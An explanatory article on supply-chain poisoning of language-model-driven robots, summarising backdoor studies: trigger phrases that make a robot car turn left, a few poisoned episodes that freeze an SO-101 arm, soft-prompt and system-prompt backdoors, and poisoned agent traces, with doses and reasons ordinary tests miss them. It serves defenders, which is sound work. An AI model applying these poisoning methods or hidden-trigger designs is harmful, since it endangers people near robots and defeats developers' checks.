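# Data provenance and poisoning detection for robots that run on language models

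## How language models control robots, and what poisoning means

Data provenance is the record of who made a dataset or model, when, from what and by which steps. Poisoning means altering training data, or a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), so that the finished model misbehaves. Both matter in robotics because developers often build a robot's model by downloading a large pretrained one, adding demonstrations or small files that other people have shared, and training it a little further. These outside parts, with the steps and services that deliver them, make up the robot's supply chain, and any single file or bundle in it is an artifact. Someone who can alter one artifact may be able to change how a robot moves near people.

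Robots use language models in two main ways. A task planner turns a request into a list of steps or a structured command, and other software controls the movement. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current joint positions, and outputs the movements directly.

### A planner that writes commands

Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, built a simple planner for a robot car. When a user types "move forward", one program sends the text to a language model on a local computer. The model returns a line of JSON, a plain-text format for labelled values: {"linear_x": 1.0, "angular_z": 0.0, "duration": 1.0}. The three values give a forward speed, a turning rate and a time in seconds. Another program converts the line into a velocity message and publishes it on a channel named /cmd_vel, and the car drives forward.

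That channel is part of ROS 2, the Robot Operating System, which despite its name is middleware, software that carries messages between other programs. ROS 2's *Concepts* page describes an anonymous publish/subscribe scheme, in which programs called nodes post messages to named topics and other nodes subscribe to them. The middleware checks that a message has the right form but cannot check whether it matches what the user asked for. If the user asks the robot to go forward, a valid command to turn left can still reach the motors.

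Larger planners add a feedback loop. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026) describe one with three modules in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*. A planning module breaks a goal such as "clean the kitchen" into steps, a translation module converts the steps into calls the hardware can execute, and a perception module sends back reports that the planner uses to correct itself. They also point out that the safety of a command depends on the robot's location, since "move forward" is harmless in an open space but catastrophic near a cliff.

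Newer designs let the model do more. In *Spatial and Semantic Reasoning for LLM-Driven Robot Navigation via MCP* (2026), the language model calls navigation tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between language models and outside software. *OpenRUA* (2026) gives an off-the-shelf coding agent a terminal on the robot's own computer, along with documentation and a few starter tools. The agent then decides what to observe and which programs to write and run. The documentation and starter tools in such a system also affect what the robot does, so they are worth protecting too.

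### A model that outputs joint positions

The chip designer Arm, in its tutorial *Fine-tune SmolVLA for an SO-101 pick-and-place task*, explains vision-language-action models (VLAs) by building up from simpler models. A large language model takes text and produces text. A vision-language model also accepts images but still produces text. A VLA adds the robot's own state as an input and produces numbers that drive motors.

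The running example comes from *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026), which uses the SO-101, a cheap open-source arm. The instruction is "Place the blue Lego on the black square". The model receives that sentence, one picture each from an overhead camera and a wrist camera, and six values for the joints and gripper. It outputs an action chunk, which is a short series of target positions, six numbers each, that the arm executes in order.

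SmolVLA (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) is a robot-control model designed to run on consumer hardware. It has 450 million parameters. About 100 million of them form an "action expert", and most of the rest belong to a pretrained vision-language model that interprets the scene. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a chunk of 50 actions. In the paper's real-robot tests, the arm finished the whole chunk before the model received new images. At 30 actions a second, that would mean moving for more than a second and a half without new images.

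For a defender, the two designs differ most in how easy their output is to read. Anyone can compare the planner's line of JSON with the request. A chunk of 50 actions is 300 numbers, and whether they make the robot reach for the brick depends on where the brick is.

VLAs learn by imitation. A person moves a "leader" arm by hand, a motorised "follower" arm copies it, and software records the images, the joint readings and the target positions. One such recording, together with its written instruction, is an episode. Training then adjusts the weights until the model's output resembles what the demonstrator did in the same situation. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *X-VLA*, give the usual objective, behaviour cloning, which in simplified notation is

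L(θ) = E[ ℓ( π_θ(o), A ) ]

Here o is an observation (images, instruction and joint state), A is the chunk of actions that the demonstrator performed next, and π_θ(o) is the chunk that a model with weights θ predicts. The function ℓ measures the gap between the two chunks, and E averages that gap over the recorded data. Training reduces this average, L. No term in the formula distinguishes good demonstrations from bad ones, so the model learns to imitate both.

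### The parts that come from outside

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models and maintains the robotics library LeRobot, publishes a guide called *Finetune SmolVLA*. It tells users to start from the published checkpoint smolvla_base, record about 50 episodes of their own task, and train for 20,000 steps, which takes roughly four hours on one data-centre GPU. The checkpoint was already trained on 22,900 episodes from 481 datasets that members of the public had uploaded. A user who follows the guide therefore adds about one episode for every 450 that strangers recorded.

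An adapter is a small set of extra trained weights that changes a base model's behaviour, and training one takes less computing than retraining the whole model. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* guide recommends adapters partly because they are easy to share, store and load. The most popular kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each large weight matrix unchanged and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 64, that means training 128,000 numbers instead of a million. Even a small adapter can change central parts of a model. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning with PEFT*, an adapter for SmolVLA by default changes some of the attention layers in the action expert, as well as the layers through which joint readings enter and actions leave.

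Soft prompts are smaller still. Zheng and colleagues trained one model on data from seven robot platforms and gave each data source its own soft prompt, a short list of learned vectors that the model processes alongside the images and the instruction. The vectors let the model adjust for differences in arms, cameras and set-up. Hugging Face's *X-VLA* documentation offers checkpoints that include these vectors, with a default of 32 per prompt. Because the vectors are numbers, nobody can check them by reading them as they could a written prompt.

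| Artifact | In a planner | In a VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | A general language model, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | A pretrained robot policy, such as smolvla_base |
| Adapter | Teaches the model the robot's command format | Fits the policy to one arm and its tasks |
| Soft prompts | Not part of the example | Learned vectors for each robot and camera set-up (X-VLA) |
| Episodes | None; the training data are pairs of requests and commands | Recorded demonstrations |
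| Instruction labels | The request in each pair | The sentence attached to each episode |
| System prompt | Fixed text that lists the commands and their JSON | Not part of the example |
| Loading code | Scripts that load the model and parse its output | Python in the model's repository, and shared simulators |

Some of these are easy to overlook. The system prompt in the planner example contains a reference library that pairs "move forward" with its JSON values, so an edit to that text could change what the car does without changing the model's weights. Labels can also be rewritten after recording. Shukor and colleagues found community datasets whose instructions were placeholders, vague commands such as "Hold", or missing entirely, and they had a separate vision-language model write new ones from sampled frames and the original text. A robot may therefore have learned from an instruction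 written by a model that the person who recorded the episode never used.

Loading code is a more familiar danger, because the code can do harm as soon as it runs, without any training. The instructions in the model card of OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter VLA, use the setting trust_remote_code=True, which lets Python from the model's repository run on the user's machine. Hugging Face's *Loading Environments from the Hub* warns that loading shared simulators also runs code from their repositories, and advises users to read the code first and pin the exact version.

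The small public adapter *IsaacLab smolVLA SO101 Multitask 8epoch LoRA* loads on top of smolvla_base, a checkpoint built on the vision-language model SmolVLM-2. SmolVLM-2 combines a language model, SmolLM2, with an image encoder, SigLIP. Anyone who installs the adapter therefore relies on all of these models and on the data used to train each one.

### Poisoning, backdoors and the ordinary test

Some poisoning makes a model worse, and ordinary testing has a fair chance of showing it. A backdoor is harder to find because the poisoned model shows the hidden behaviour only when a trigger is present. A backdoor is in the model's weights before the robot is switched on, unlike a jailbreak, in which someone manipulates the model with a crafted prompt while it runs.

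In the planner example, the trigger is the phrase "robot car". With the poisoned adapter loaded, "move the car forward" produces the correct command, but "move the robot car forward" produces a quarter turn to the left. Xie and Wei-Kocsis assumed that the attacker cannot control what users type, so an innocent user can set off the behaviour with ordinary words. In the VLA example, the trigger is an odd made-up word in the instruction. The poisoned episodes have that word in their labels, and their recorded actions hold the arm in one fixed pose. A trigger can also be an object in view or, as in *State Backdoor* (2026), the arm's starting pose.

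Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is the share of triggered trials in which the planted behaviour occurs, and by clean performance, which is how well the model does its normal task without the trigger. Xie and Wei-Kocsis counted an attack as successful only when the car turned left after the user had asked for something else, so correct left turns were not counted. Bühler and Schutera instead reported how often the robot arm still completed its task when the trigger word was present. Their unpoisoned model also did worse when this unusual word appeared, presumably because the word was not in its training data, so the poisoned model's completion rate has to be compared with the unpoisoned model's.

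A competent attacker wants both measurements high, and the training objective makes that possible. With N clean examples and k poisoned ones, the average that training minimises splits in two:

L = (N · L_clean + k · L_triggered) / (N + k)

The trigger marks which inputs belong to the second term, so a large network can learn both the normal task and the planted behaviour without doing worse at either. An ordinary acceptance test estimates only L_clean. In Hugging Face's guide, for instance, users run ten test episodes with the same task description they used while recording. Bühler and Schutera's poisoned arm would do as well on such a test as the clean one, since both placed the brick in about half of their attempts on ordinary instructions. Checking predictions against held-out recordings would not have revealed the poisoning either, because the error on clean instructions stayed the same.

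Running more tests of the same kind helps little. Suppose a trigger appears by chance in one ordinary request in a thousand. Ten rollouts (runs of the model on a task from start to finish) will miss it 99 times in 100, and a thousand rollouts will still miss it more than a third of the time. If the trigger is a word that nobody on the test team would use, the number of rollouts makes no difference. Even if a rollout does include the trigger, testers may mistake the result for an ordinary failure when the robot arm already fails half its attempts without the trigger. Users also cannot rely on their own clean fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, since the one in *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) survived it.

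### Four questions about a downloaded model

The words "genuine" and "trusted" cover at least four properties of a model, though people often ask about them as if they were one. Each property requires different evidence.

Integrity means that the file's bytes are those the publisher released. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, can show whether they match. Provenance is the history of who made the artifact and from what. The evidence for it is a record, which may be incomplete or false; signatures and attestations (signed statements about how someone made a file) make the record harder to forge. Origin is the earlier model that the weights descend from. A record may name this parent model, and comparing the two models' weights can test the claim. Behaviour concerns whether the model does what its user intends on all the inputs it will meet, including those nobody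 thought to try.

Xie and Wei-Kocsis do not draw these distinctions, but their poisoned adapter illustrates them. They trained it on about 500 clean pairs of requests and commands and 300 poisoned ones. An honest robotics team could end up with the same data if it accepted the 300 poisoned pairs from an outside contributor and nobody read them closely. The team could then train an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, publish it with a hash, and truthfully list its own name, the date, the base model, the dataset and the training settings. When an integrator downloaded the file, the hash would match, the record would be accurate, and the adapter would belong to the Llama model the team named, so integrity, provenance and origin would all hold. The robot car would still turn left when a warehouse worker said "move the robot car forward".

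Only the contributor in this example was dishonest. A stronger signature would have changed nothing, because the signed file would have been the same. Conversely, an unsigned adapter from an unknown account may work correctly. The accurate record helps the integrator by naming the dataset to inspect, which contains requests to go forward paired with commands to turn left.

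## Judging how exposed a robot is to poisoned data and models

Few teams can check every externally sourced part of a robot with equal care, so they first have to decide which parts matter most. A part's exposure depends on who could alter it before it reaches the robot, how little they would have to alter, and what the robot would then do. Exposure is separate from the probability of an attack, which the experiments below don't measure. In all of them, researchers poisoned their own models, so the results show only what an attacker could achieve.

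A team can list the entry points most easily by working backwards from the files that the robot loads. It writes down what went into each file, then what went into each of those ingredients, until every branch ends at something the team made itself or at someone it cannot identify. For the robot car, one branch leads from the adapter to its training pairs and then to whoever contributed them.

### Who can plant a backdoor and who can set it off

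Some entry points are open to almost anyone. Bühler and Schutera built their poisoned episodes from existing recordings, so doing the same to a public dataset would require an account but not a robot. The web pages that language models learn from are similarly open. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assumed an attacker whose only access is the ability to add documents to a model's training text.

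Other entry points require the attacker to hold a particular position. An adapter's publisher controls everything that goes into it. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, studied soft prompts for task planners and assumed an attacker who either supplies the training data or has access to where the tuning happens. The language model runs on a central server that this attacker cannot tamper with. Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Sabotage*, considered a company that offers a robot controller as an online service and writes the system prompt, which the customer never sees.

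An attacker may also need a second kind of access to supply the trigger once the robot is in use. A user can unknowingly set off the backdoor in the robot car by typing "robot car". One of the triggers in MuTRAP is "herical", which no ordinary user would type, so the attacker needs a way to get the word into a request. In *State Backdoor*, someone has to move the arm's joints to a particular starting pose, which the paper suggests a maintenance technician could do while recalibrating the arm. The trigger in Silent Sabotage is a sequence of the robot's own past moves, so nobody needs to be present.

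A team can therefore reduce its exposure to rare triggers by restricting who may send requests or adjust the hardware. These restrictions do little against ordinary triggers, which may also be more effective. Hu and colleagues compared rare and ordinary triggers in an agent that types commands into a computer, using equal amounts of poison. A kind of file path that occurs naturally in users' requests set off the planted command on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% for a string of odd characters. They counted a prompt if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower.

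### How few episodes can disable an arm

Among the robot experiments here, Bühler and Schutera's used the smallest amount of poisoned training data. They recorded 400 demonstrations of 15 seconds each, set 80 aside for testing, and trained a SmolVLA model on the other 320. Starting from that model, they trained three more on the same 320 demonstrations plus zero, one or three poisoned ones. Each of these three models made 120 attempts on the real arm, 30 with ordinary instructions and 90 with the trigger word at the start, middle or end of the instruction. An attempt succeeded if the brick reached the square within 30 seconds.

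| Poisoned episodes added | Success with ordinary instructions (30 attempts) | Success with the trigger word (90 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

Compared with the unpoisoned model, then, the three poisoned episodes account for a fall from 27.8% to zero, and not from 50%.

After zero successes in 90 attempts, the arm's true success rate could still be as high as about 3.3%, at the usual 95% confidence and provided that the attempts were independent. If the true rate were p, the chance of 90 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^90, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3.3%. This limit applies only to the one trained model that was tested. A model trained with three different poisoned episodes might behave differently, and the experiment did not measure that variation.

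The evidence that poisoning did not affect ordinary performance is weaker, because it rests on 30 attempts per model. With 15 successes in 30, the true success rate could be between about 33% and 67%, so a loss of ten percentage points would have been easy to miss.

The arm also failed in different ways. Bühler and Schutera compared each model's predicted joint angles with the held-out recordings and scaled the result so that 1 is the best value in the experiment and 0 the worst. With the trigger word present, the model trained on three poisoned episodes scored 0.17 because it sent the arm to one fixed pose. The model trained on a single poisoned episode scored 0.94, the same as it scored without the trigger. Its arm still moved roughly as it should but rarely finished the task. An operator would notice an arm stuck in one pose much more readily than this second failure.

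*State Backdoor* used a larger dose of poisoned data and tested more models. The researchers poisoned 10% of each of five 100-episode datasets, one per task, and trained five kinds of model on them, including SmolVLA and OpenVLA. On a real SO-101 arm, between 89.5% and 98.3% of attempts from the triggering pose failed, depending on the task and the model. The success rate from the normal pose fell by less than four percentage points. Because the trigger is a joint position, a reviewer would see no strange object in the camera images, but the joint readings would show a group of episodes that all begin in the same unusual pose.

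The attack success rates in this study count every failed attempt, whatever the cause, and the poisoned SmolVLA model failed about 12% of its pick-and-place attempts even without the trigger. More importantly, the study doesn't report how often an unpoisoned model fails when it starts from the triggering pose, the comparison that made such a difference in Bühler and Schutera's experiment. The problem is clearest in a set of long simulated tasks, where a poisoned ACT model failed 45.7% of attempts with the trigger and 51.7% without it, so the trigger had no visible effect.

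Both experiments only made the robot fail. Making it follow a path chosen by the attacker is harder, because the planted behaviour has to persist through many successive actions. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports that this makes it harder to combine a low dose of poison, a reliable attack and good performance on clean inputs. The paper nevertheless describes such an attack with only 1% of the training data poisoned, using a trigger object whose appearance, size and position were optimised. Defenders should therefore not assume that a small dose can only freeze a robot.

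### What an attacker has to change in a planner

In a planner, the location of the poison matters as well as the amount. Xie and Wei-Kocsis trained two kinds of poisoned adapter for four language models of seven to nine billion parameters. In the first kind, the poisoned examples changed the model's intermediate text, so that a request containing "robot car" produced the words "Turn left". The ROS 2 program then asked the model for the JSON command, and the model usually wrote the one that the user had wanted. In the second kind, the poisoned examples contained the JSON itself. These adapters made the robot turn left in about 83% of triggered requests, averaged over the four models, in tests that included a simulator and a real car. (A second model that compared each command with the request blocked most of these turns, but slowed the robot down.)

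Accuracy on ordinary requests stayed above 93%, compared with nearly 100% before poisoning. A team might notice a difference of several points if it had a clean version of the adapter, but a team that has downloaded only the poisoned one has no baseline for comparison.

The share of poisoned data was also large, at 300 poisoned pairs to 500 clean ones. Anyone who read ten randomly chosen lines of that training file would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one poisoned pair. But an adapter ships without its training data, so the person installing it cannot make this check unless the publisher releases the dataset. Xie and Wei-Kocsis used only this ratio, so their result does not show how small a share would have been enough.

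Soft prompts can also carry a backdoor. Al Nahian and colleagues left seven language models unchanged and trained 64 soft-prompt vectors for each, using 5,000 examples of household tasks and a poison ratio of 10%. Each of two trigger words produced the complete harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of test requests, depending on the model. On requests without a trigger, at least 99.4% of responses were free of the planted behaviour. A team that verified only the language model on the server would miss the backdoor, because it is in the soft prompt.

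These percentages describe written plans. To show that a robot could carry one out, the researchers connected a poisoned planner to a real arm and gave it a toy knife and a toy hand. When a request to serve an apple included the trigger word, the plan was to put the apple on a cutting board, pick up the knife and cut the hand. The demonstration covered one plan and did not measure a success rate.

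In a household simulator, average success on ordinary plans was slightly higher after poisoning for all five models tested, but success on individual tasks changed much more. With Llama-2-7B, success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. A tester who looked only at the average would have missed these changes. Because they are large in both directions, they may be due more to retraining than to the poison.

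Silent Sabotage required no training. Obidov and colleagues added one rule to the system prompt of a controller for four-legged robots, which was to stop if the list of recent moves contained a certain sequence of three. They tested three language models, three simulated robots and three room layouts, with ten triggered trials of each combination. The attack worked in 269 of the 270 trials. In the other, the robot had left the room before the researchers activated the trigger.

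That result mostly shows that large language models follow instructions. The researchers wrote the triggering moves into the robot's memory after its first 20 steps, so the experiment does not show how often a robot would make those moves by itself. A robot that picked at random from six possible moves would complete a given sequence of three about once in 216 steps. A robot looking for a door would probably do so less often, because the sequence includes a step to the right followed directly by a step to the left. Without the trigger, the altered controller got the robot out of the room in 240 of 270 trials, but the study included no trials with an unaltered prompt for comparison.

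How exposed a team is to this attack depends mainly on whether it can read the prompt. The planted rule is in plain English, so someone reviewing the prompt would see it at once, but a customer who rents the controller as a service cannot review the prompt.

### Agents trained on recordings of other agents

Some newer planners, such as the one in *OpenRUA*, are coding agents with a terminal on the robot's computer. Developers often train such agents on traces, step-by-step recordings of a stronger "teacher" agent at work. Traces play roughly the same role as episodes do for a VLA, and an attacker can poison them in the same way. In *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

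In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) at Northeastern University and Microsoft measured how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor in a coding agent. They collected about 2,400 traces in which a large model solved programming tasks correctly, added poisoned traces, and trained two smaller models of four and nine billion parameters on the mixture. In a poisoned trace, the agent encounters a trigger in a tool's output and then runs a harmful command. The tests used software projects, not robots, but a robot whose planner is a coding agent would run such a command on its own computer.

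The attack needed much more poisoned data than Bühler and Schutera's did. With up to 10 poisoned traces for every 100 clean ones, the backdoor sometimes worked on tasks like those in training but never in five unfamiliar software projects. With 25 per 100, or about 600 poisoned traces, it worked in at least 86% of trials on familiar tasks and 33% to 63% of trials in the unfamiliar projects. With 50 per 100, or about 1,200, it worked in 84% to 95% of trials in the unfamiliar projects.

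Bühler and Schutera tested their arm on a familiar task, in the same place and with the same brick and square as in the recorded demonstrations. Their three episodes were enough under those conditions. Whether three would be enough on another bench with other objects is unknown, and the coding study gives some reason to doubt it.

Syros and colleagues also found that the poisoned traces had to include reasoning in which the agent openly mentions the trigger. Without that text, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. Xie and Wei-Kocsis found that poisoning the reasoning alone did not affect the motors of their robot car. The results are compatible because a separate step wrote the car's commands and could go back to the user's original request, while in the coding agent the poison covered both the reasoning and the command that followed. The reasoning text in poisoned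 traces is useful evidence for a reviewer because it names the trigger.

In both studies, the poison also had to fit the command format the software expects. The coding researchers prepared their traces with one agent program and then ran the poisoned models in others. In the program whose command format differed most, the backdoor's average success rate fell from 97% to 37% for the smaller model and from 91% to 63% for the larger one. A backdoor made for one robot's interface may therefore be weaker on another's. The researchers also showed that a backdoor can depend on the software around the model, so a team should test a model in the set-up where it will run.

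### Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters

All the robot experiments used small training sets. To apply their results to a large public collection, a defender has to know whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples. The community collection used to train SmolVLA's base checkpoint has 22,900 episodes. Bühler and Schutera applied their poisoning rate of about 1% to it and got roughly 230 poisoned episodes. If an attacker needs only a fixed number, three would be enough, or 0.013% of the collection.

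The number of episodes a reviewer has to watch depends heavily on how many are poisoned. Suppose the reviewer picks episodes at random and recognises every poisoned one. If the collection contains 230 poisoned episodes, watching about 300 episodes gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it contains three, the reviewer has to watch about 14,500 for the same chance.

The best-known evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of samples comes from text. Bühler and Schutera quote Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that about 250 poisoned documents reliably poison language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues describe this number as nearly constant regardless of the size of the training corpus, and they note that the planted behaviour was simpler than the one they studied.

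Their own experiment, from October 2026, shows that a harder goal can require far more poisoned documents. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text that included poisoned documents, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. With the trigger made of odd characters, a model of four billion parameters produced the harmful command on 20% of prompts after training on 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.8% after 50,000, and 1.4% after 2,500. So 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, had almost no effect. Each figure comes from a single training run and again counts a prompt if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the difference between the two lower figures is probably noise.

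However, the experiment does not show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters. The corpus stayed the same size, so reducing the number reduced the share by the same factor. The coding study has the same limitation because it added different amounts of poison to one set of 2,400 traces.

There is a simple reason not to carry the 250-document result straight over to robots. Suppose that training draws M examples from a set with N clean and k poisoned ones. The expected number of times that the model sees a poisoned example is

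M · k / (N + k)

If the model goes through the data once, M equals N + k and the result is k, so only the number of poisoned examples matters, however large the clean set is. If M is fixed in advance, the result is proportional to the poisoned share of the data. Hu and colleagues trained their language models in a single pass. Robot developers often fix the number of training steps instead. Hugging Face's guide uses 20,000, and Bühler and Schutera used 40,000. With a fixed number of steps, moving three poisoned episodes from a set of 323 to one of 22,900 would make the model train on them about 70 times less often. Training for longer on the larger set would make up part of the difference. The formula only gives how often the model trains on poisoned examples, and none of these experiments measured how often a VLA has to train on them for the poisoning to work.

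The projection to 230 episodes also places the poison at an earlier stage of training. Bühler and Schutera added it in the last stage, just before they tested the arm. Episodes in the community collection enter much earlier, and users then fine-tune the resulting checkpoint on their own demonstrations. Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor in a text agent can survive later fine-tuning on clean data, but they did not test a robot.

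Published poisoning rates also can't be compared directly, because they use different denominators. The "50%" in the coding study means 50 poisoned traces for every 100 clean ones. The researchers also added an extra clean trace for each poisoned one, so only a quarter of all the traces were poisoned. Xie and Wei-Kocsis's 300 poisoned pairs would be "60%" by the same measure, but they are 37.5% of the file. Hu and colleagues measured the poisoned share in tokens. A defender comparing studies should use the raw counts.

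An experiment could test fairly directly whether a small, fixed number of poisoned episodes still compromises a VLA as the clean data grows. It would keep three poisoned episodes and increase the clean ones from 320 to 3,200 and then to 32,000, once with a fixed number of training steps and once with a fixed number of passes over the data. Until someone runs it, it is safer to assume that a handful of poisoned episodes could be enough and not to rely on random sampling to find them.

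### A ranking for two robots

The table below applies these results to two robots. The first is the robot car, whose team runs Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a local computer, with an adapter downloaded from a public site and a system prompt the team wrote. The second is an SO-101 arm whose owner fine-tunes smolvla_base on 50 episodes of their own and a few hundred recorded by strangers.

The order is a judgement, since no formula combines reach, dose and effect. For the car, the adapter comes first because anyone could have published it and the team cannot see the data behind it. The base model comes last because an attacker would have to get very many documents into its training text. For the arm, the borrowed episodes come before the base checkpoint because the experiments show directly that poisoning works at that stage. The table leaves out loading code because a team can review it like other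 software.

Small changes to a robot can change which risk ranks first. If the car's team rented its planner as an online service, the hidden system prompt would become the top risk, because a single sentence in the prompt is enough to poison the planner and the team could not read it. If the owner of the arm stopped using strangers' episodes, the base checkpoint would become the main concern. The severity of the effect also depends on the surroundings, since an arm that freezes on a workbench is a nuisance but a vehicle that turns without warning can injure someone.

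| Robot and rank | Entry point | Who could alter it | Amount that worked in tests | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 1 | Downloaded adapter | Its publisher, or a contributor to its training data | 300 of 800 training pairs (Xie and Wei-Kocsis) | Wrong left turn in about 83% of triggered requests |
| Car, 2 | System prompt | Anyone who can edit the robot's configuration | One added rule (Obidov and colleagues) | Attack worked in 269 of 270 simulated trials |
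| Car, 3 | Base model | Anyone whose web pages enter its training text | 500,000 documents (Hu and colleagues) | Harmful command on up to 92.7% of prompts within 32 attempts; text agent only |
| Arm, 1 | Strangers' episodes used for fine-tuning | Anyone who uploads a dataset that the owner uses | 3 of 323 episodes (Bühler and Schutera) | Arm went to a fixed pose; no success in 90 triggered attempts |
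| Arm, 2 | Base checkpoint | Anyone who contributed to the community collection | Not tested; projections run from 3 to about 230 of 22,900 episodes | Not tested |
| Arm, 3 | Strangers' episodes together with the starting pose | A contributor who can also adjust the arm, or has help from someone who can | 10 of 100 episodes (*State Backdoor*) | 89.5% to 98.3% of triggered attempts failed |

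## Recording where robot training data came from

The owner of the SO-101 arm wants to use a few hundred episodes that strangers recorded, and three bad ones could be enough to disable the arm. A provenance record lets the owner see who supplied each episode and what has happened to it since. This narrows the search if the arm later misbehaves, but the record won't identify the bad episodes in advance. The community data behind SmolVLA shows how much of this information is lost when nobody sets out to keep it.

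### Who recorded SmolVLA's training data

Shukor and colleagues list their 481 datasets in an appendix, by Hugging Face account and dataset name. Hugging Face's *Community Dataset v1*, a released subset with 128 of the datasets and about half of the 22,900 episodes, credits 55 contributors. A later collection, Hugging Face's *Lerobot Community Datasets v3*, has 50,622 episodes from 235 contributors. An account does not always identify one person. One of the 235 is an account named after a worldwide hackathon, with 31 datasets, and any participant could have been moving the arm.

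Merging the datasets removed more of the history. The released subset keeps the original account names as folder names. In one such folder in Hugging Face's *community_dataset_v1*, every commit is by a Hugging Face employee who uploaded the files in bulk. To find out when the contributor added or changed an episode, a defender would have to check the contributor's own repository, if it still exists.

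Shukor and colleagues chose the datasets by robot type, number of episodes, overall data quality and frame coverage. For the released subset, Hugging Face mentions frame rate, a minimum number of episodes and a check of video quality. Neither description gives thresholds, so an outsider can't repeat the selection. Some dataset names end in "_cropped_resized" and otherwise match the name of another dataset in the collection. These are probably processed copies, so a poisoned episode in one of them might count twice. Other names end in "_anomaly" or "_error", which may mean someone recorded failures on purpose.

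Shukor and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct to rewrite the task labels, asking it for one sentence of at most 30 characters that began with an action verb. "Place the blue Lego on the black square" has 39 characters, so a label within the limit would have to omit a detail. For the released subset, however, Hugging Face reports that its team "manually curated" the task descriptions. People may have corrected the model's sentences or replaced them, and it is unclear from the two accounts which text the published checkpoint was trained on.

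An attacker could therefore also poison the data through the labelling model. Anyone who altered that model could change instructions across all 481 datasets without changing the recordings.

The rewriting may also have protected the data by accident. A model that has to describe a task in 30 characters might well drop an odd made-up word like the trigger Bühler and Schutera planted. Their projection of about 230 poisoned episodes assumes that the trigger word would survive into training, but nobody seems to have tested whether it would.

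### What to write down for each episode

Provenance is easiest to collect during recording, because the software already has most of it. The recording command in Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0* guide takes a type and an ID for each arm, the resolution and frame rate of each camera, and the task sentence. A team would have to add the rest of the provenance itself.

| Field | What to write | Why a defender needs it |
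|---|---|---|
| Contributor | The account or public key that submits the episode | Groups everything that came from one source |
| Operator | A pseudonym for the person who moved the leader arm | Separates people who share an account |
| Robot and calibration | Arm model, arm ID and a hash of the calibration file | Makes joint readings from different arms comparable |
| Cameras | Position, resolution and frame rate of each | Shows which view an image came from |
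| Instruction | The exact sentence used during recording | Preserves the wording before anyone relabels it |
| Time and software | Start time, number of frames and program version | Places the episode before or after a known problem |
| Hashes | One each for the joint data, each video and the finished record | Reveals later changes |

Calibration, which is easy to forget, determines which physical pose a joint reading corresponds to, so the same reading can represent different poses on two arms. A reviewer looking for a shared starting pose like the one in *State Backdoor* needs readings on a common scale.

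Camera names are also unreliable. Shukor and colleagues found that "images.laptop" could mean a top, side or wrist view, depending on the dataset, so they had to map every camera to a standard name by hand.

Numbers in the record should come from the finished files. The developer justinstrong trained on the v3 collection and found datasets whose metadata listed more frames than the files contained (*Pi0.5 Action Expert Adaptation for SO-100/101 Multi-Task Manipulation*). The mismatch was probably accidental, and the developer noticed it only because training crashed.

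### Logging every later change

After recording, the rule is to keep the old version and add an entry for the new one. Each entry has the hashes of the input and output, the program and its version, the settings, the date and the person responsible. The remaining details depend on the change:

- **Trimming:** the first and last frames that remain.
- **Resampling:** the old and new frame rates and the method. Going from 30 to 15 frames a second turns a 15-second episode from 450 frames into 225. If the program averages neighbouring actions, the new file contains arm positions that no operator recorded.
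- **Merging:** for each new episode number, the source repository, its exact revision and the old episode number.
- **Relabelling:** the old and new sentences, and the person or model that wrote the new one.
- **Removal:** what went and why.

People leave removals out of provenance records more often than any other kind of entry. The v3 collection started with 851 datasets and ended with 791, which is 60 fewer. Hugging Face attributes 25 to 35 of the removals to missing videos and incompatible data types, and says another 16 datasets with conversion failures were fixed. That leaves at least 25 removals without a stated reason. The reasons may well have been mundane, but a defender has no way to confirm that.

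The log that justinstrong kept is much better. It records the selection of 10,155 episodes from the same collection and includes a published filtering script, a fixed random seed and an index of each episode's dataset, number, task and verified length. Anyone with the same files can rerun the selection in about two minutes and compare the results. The index has no hashes, though, so it would still match if somebody replaced a video with another of the same length.

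The selection also limited each task and each contributor to 200 episodes. Justinstrong wanted variety (one contributor had supplied 1,916 episodes of moving a single chess piece), but the limit also keeps any account from supplying more than about 2% of the data. This protects only modestly against poisoning, because 200 episodes is far more than three and one person can open several accounts.

Relabelling needs the most careful log because current tools do so much of it. Hugging Face's *Annotation Pipeline* describes lerobot-annotate, a program that runs a vision-language model on each episode's video to write subtasks, plans and, by default, ten rephrasings of the instruction. If the original instruction is missing or very short, the model derives one from the video. For the arm owner's 50 episodes, the program could produce 500 instructions that no person typed.

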